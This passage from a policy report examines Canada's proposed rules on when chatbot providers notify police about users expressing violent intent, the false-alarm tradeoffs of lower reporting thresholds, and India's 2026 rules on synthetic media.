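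The bill's chatbot provisions do not require providers to suspend anyone, and they impose no direct duty to call the police. The Commission must issue guidelines on when a provider "should" notify the RCMP. These would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will commit an act causing death or serious injury. That threshold is much lower than a credible and imminent risk, and the June 2025 conversations might well have met it. The bill also allows regulations on how providers must handle users who express violent intentions, so the government could add stricter duties later.

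Each provider would have to submit a safety plan describing its criteria, if any, for contacting police and how many times it did so. It would also have to publish most of the plan, leaving out details of individual referrals. The bill does not require providers to search proactively for harmful content, so a company could miss patterns across an account and still comply with that part of the bill. It would still need to detect violent intentions during a conversation to interrupt the exchange.

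According to the law-firm network GALA, companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, but they could defend themselves by showing due diligence.

Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argued in March against adding chatbots to a broad online harms law, since an earlier bill had failed largely because it covered too much. He preferred a separate law that would make companies fully disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Such a law would let outsiders compare thresholds, but it would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

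### Earlier reports and false alarms

A lower threshold for contacting police would catch more attackers, but it would also expose many more innocent people to investigation. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 10 are planning serious violence. A strict rule might identify 3 of them and wrongly report 10 other people. A looser rule might identify 8 but wrongly report 1 in 10,000 of the rest, or about 1,000 people. The looser rule would find five more potential attackers, with about 200 additional false reports for each one.

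Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the police do with a report. A chance to prevent a massacre could justify two hundred discreet checks, but two hundred armed visits to people's homes would be dangerous. Police also have limited time and could miss the serious reports among many weak ones. The law professor Emily Laidlaw called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

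Surveillance has drawbacks even when nobody contacts the police. The Logic noted that chatbot conversations are much more intimate and private than the social media posts covered by earlier Canadian bills. Someone who stops discussing violent thoughts for fear of being reported could also miss a chance to be directed to help. Department of Justice Canada's legal assessment, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects.

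These objections are strong against automatically reporting every violent message, but much weaker for accounts that trained staff have read and banned for violence, because human review removes many false positives and the provider has already judged the conduct serious. A ban also does not stop an attack planned offline, and the provider may see less if the person moves to another service. A sensible rule would have experts assess such accounts before or soon after a ban and refer worrying cases to a specialised police contact, even if no date or target is known.

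The Tumbler Ridge case alone cannot establish the right reporting threshold. Warning signs are easy to recognise after an attack, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar accounts it reviewed in 2025 whose owners harmed nobody. That figure would show how many other people OpenAI would have reported to the police under a rule strict enough to catch this attacker. A report would have given the police a chance to intervene, but it might not have prevented the attack.

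### India's rules on synthetic media

India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". The term means artificial or altered audio, images and video that look or sound real, so it does not cover ordinary chatbot text. The changes took effect on 20 February.

A service that lets people create synthetic media must use reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful material, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and false documents. It must label lawful synthetic media and, where technically feasible, embed information that helps trace its origin. Under the amended rules, services must remind users at least every three months that violations can lead to content removal or loss of access. Services with creation tools must also warn that misuse can lead to account suspension or termination, criminal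 penalties and, where the law permits, disclosure of the user's identity to a victim.

Once a service learns of a violation, through a complaint or its own checks, it must act promptly. Its options include removing the material and suspending or terminating the account. The rules don't set a number of strikes or require termination in every case, so a service can respond to a first minor violation with a milder measure. If another law makes the offence reportable, the service must also report it to the authorities.

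A service that fails to meet these duties can lose its protection under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields intermediaries from liability for content supplied by others. The threat is less clear for a chatbot provider, which may not qualify for that protection at all because its model helps to create the content.

The Indian rules expressly cover tools that create synthetic media, so they apply to image generators such as Grok much more directly than Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act does. But they do not clearly require a service to count refused requests. They are even less likely to apply to someone who repeatedly asks for malware code, since the output would be text.
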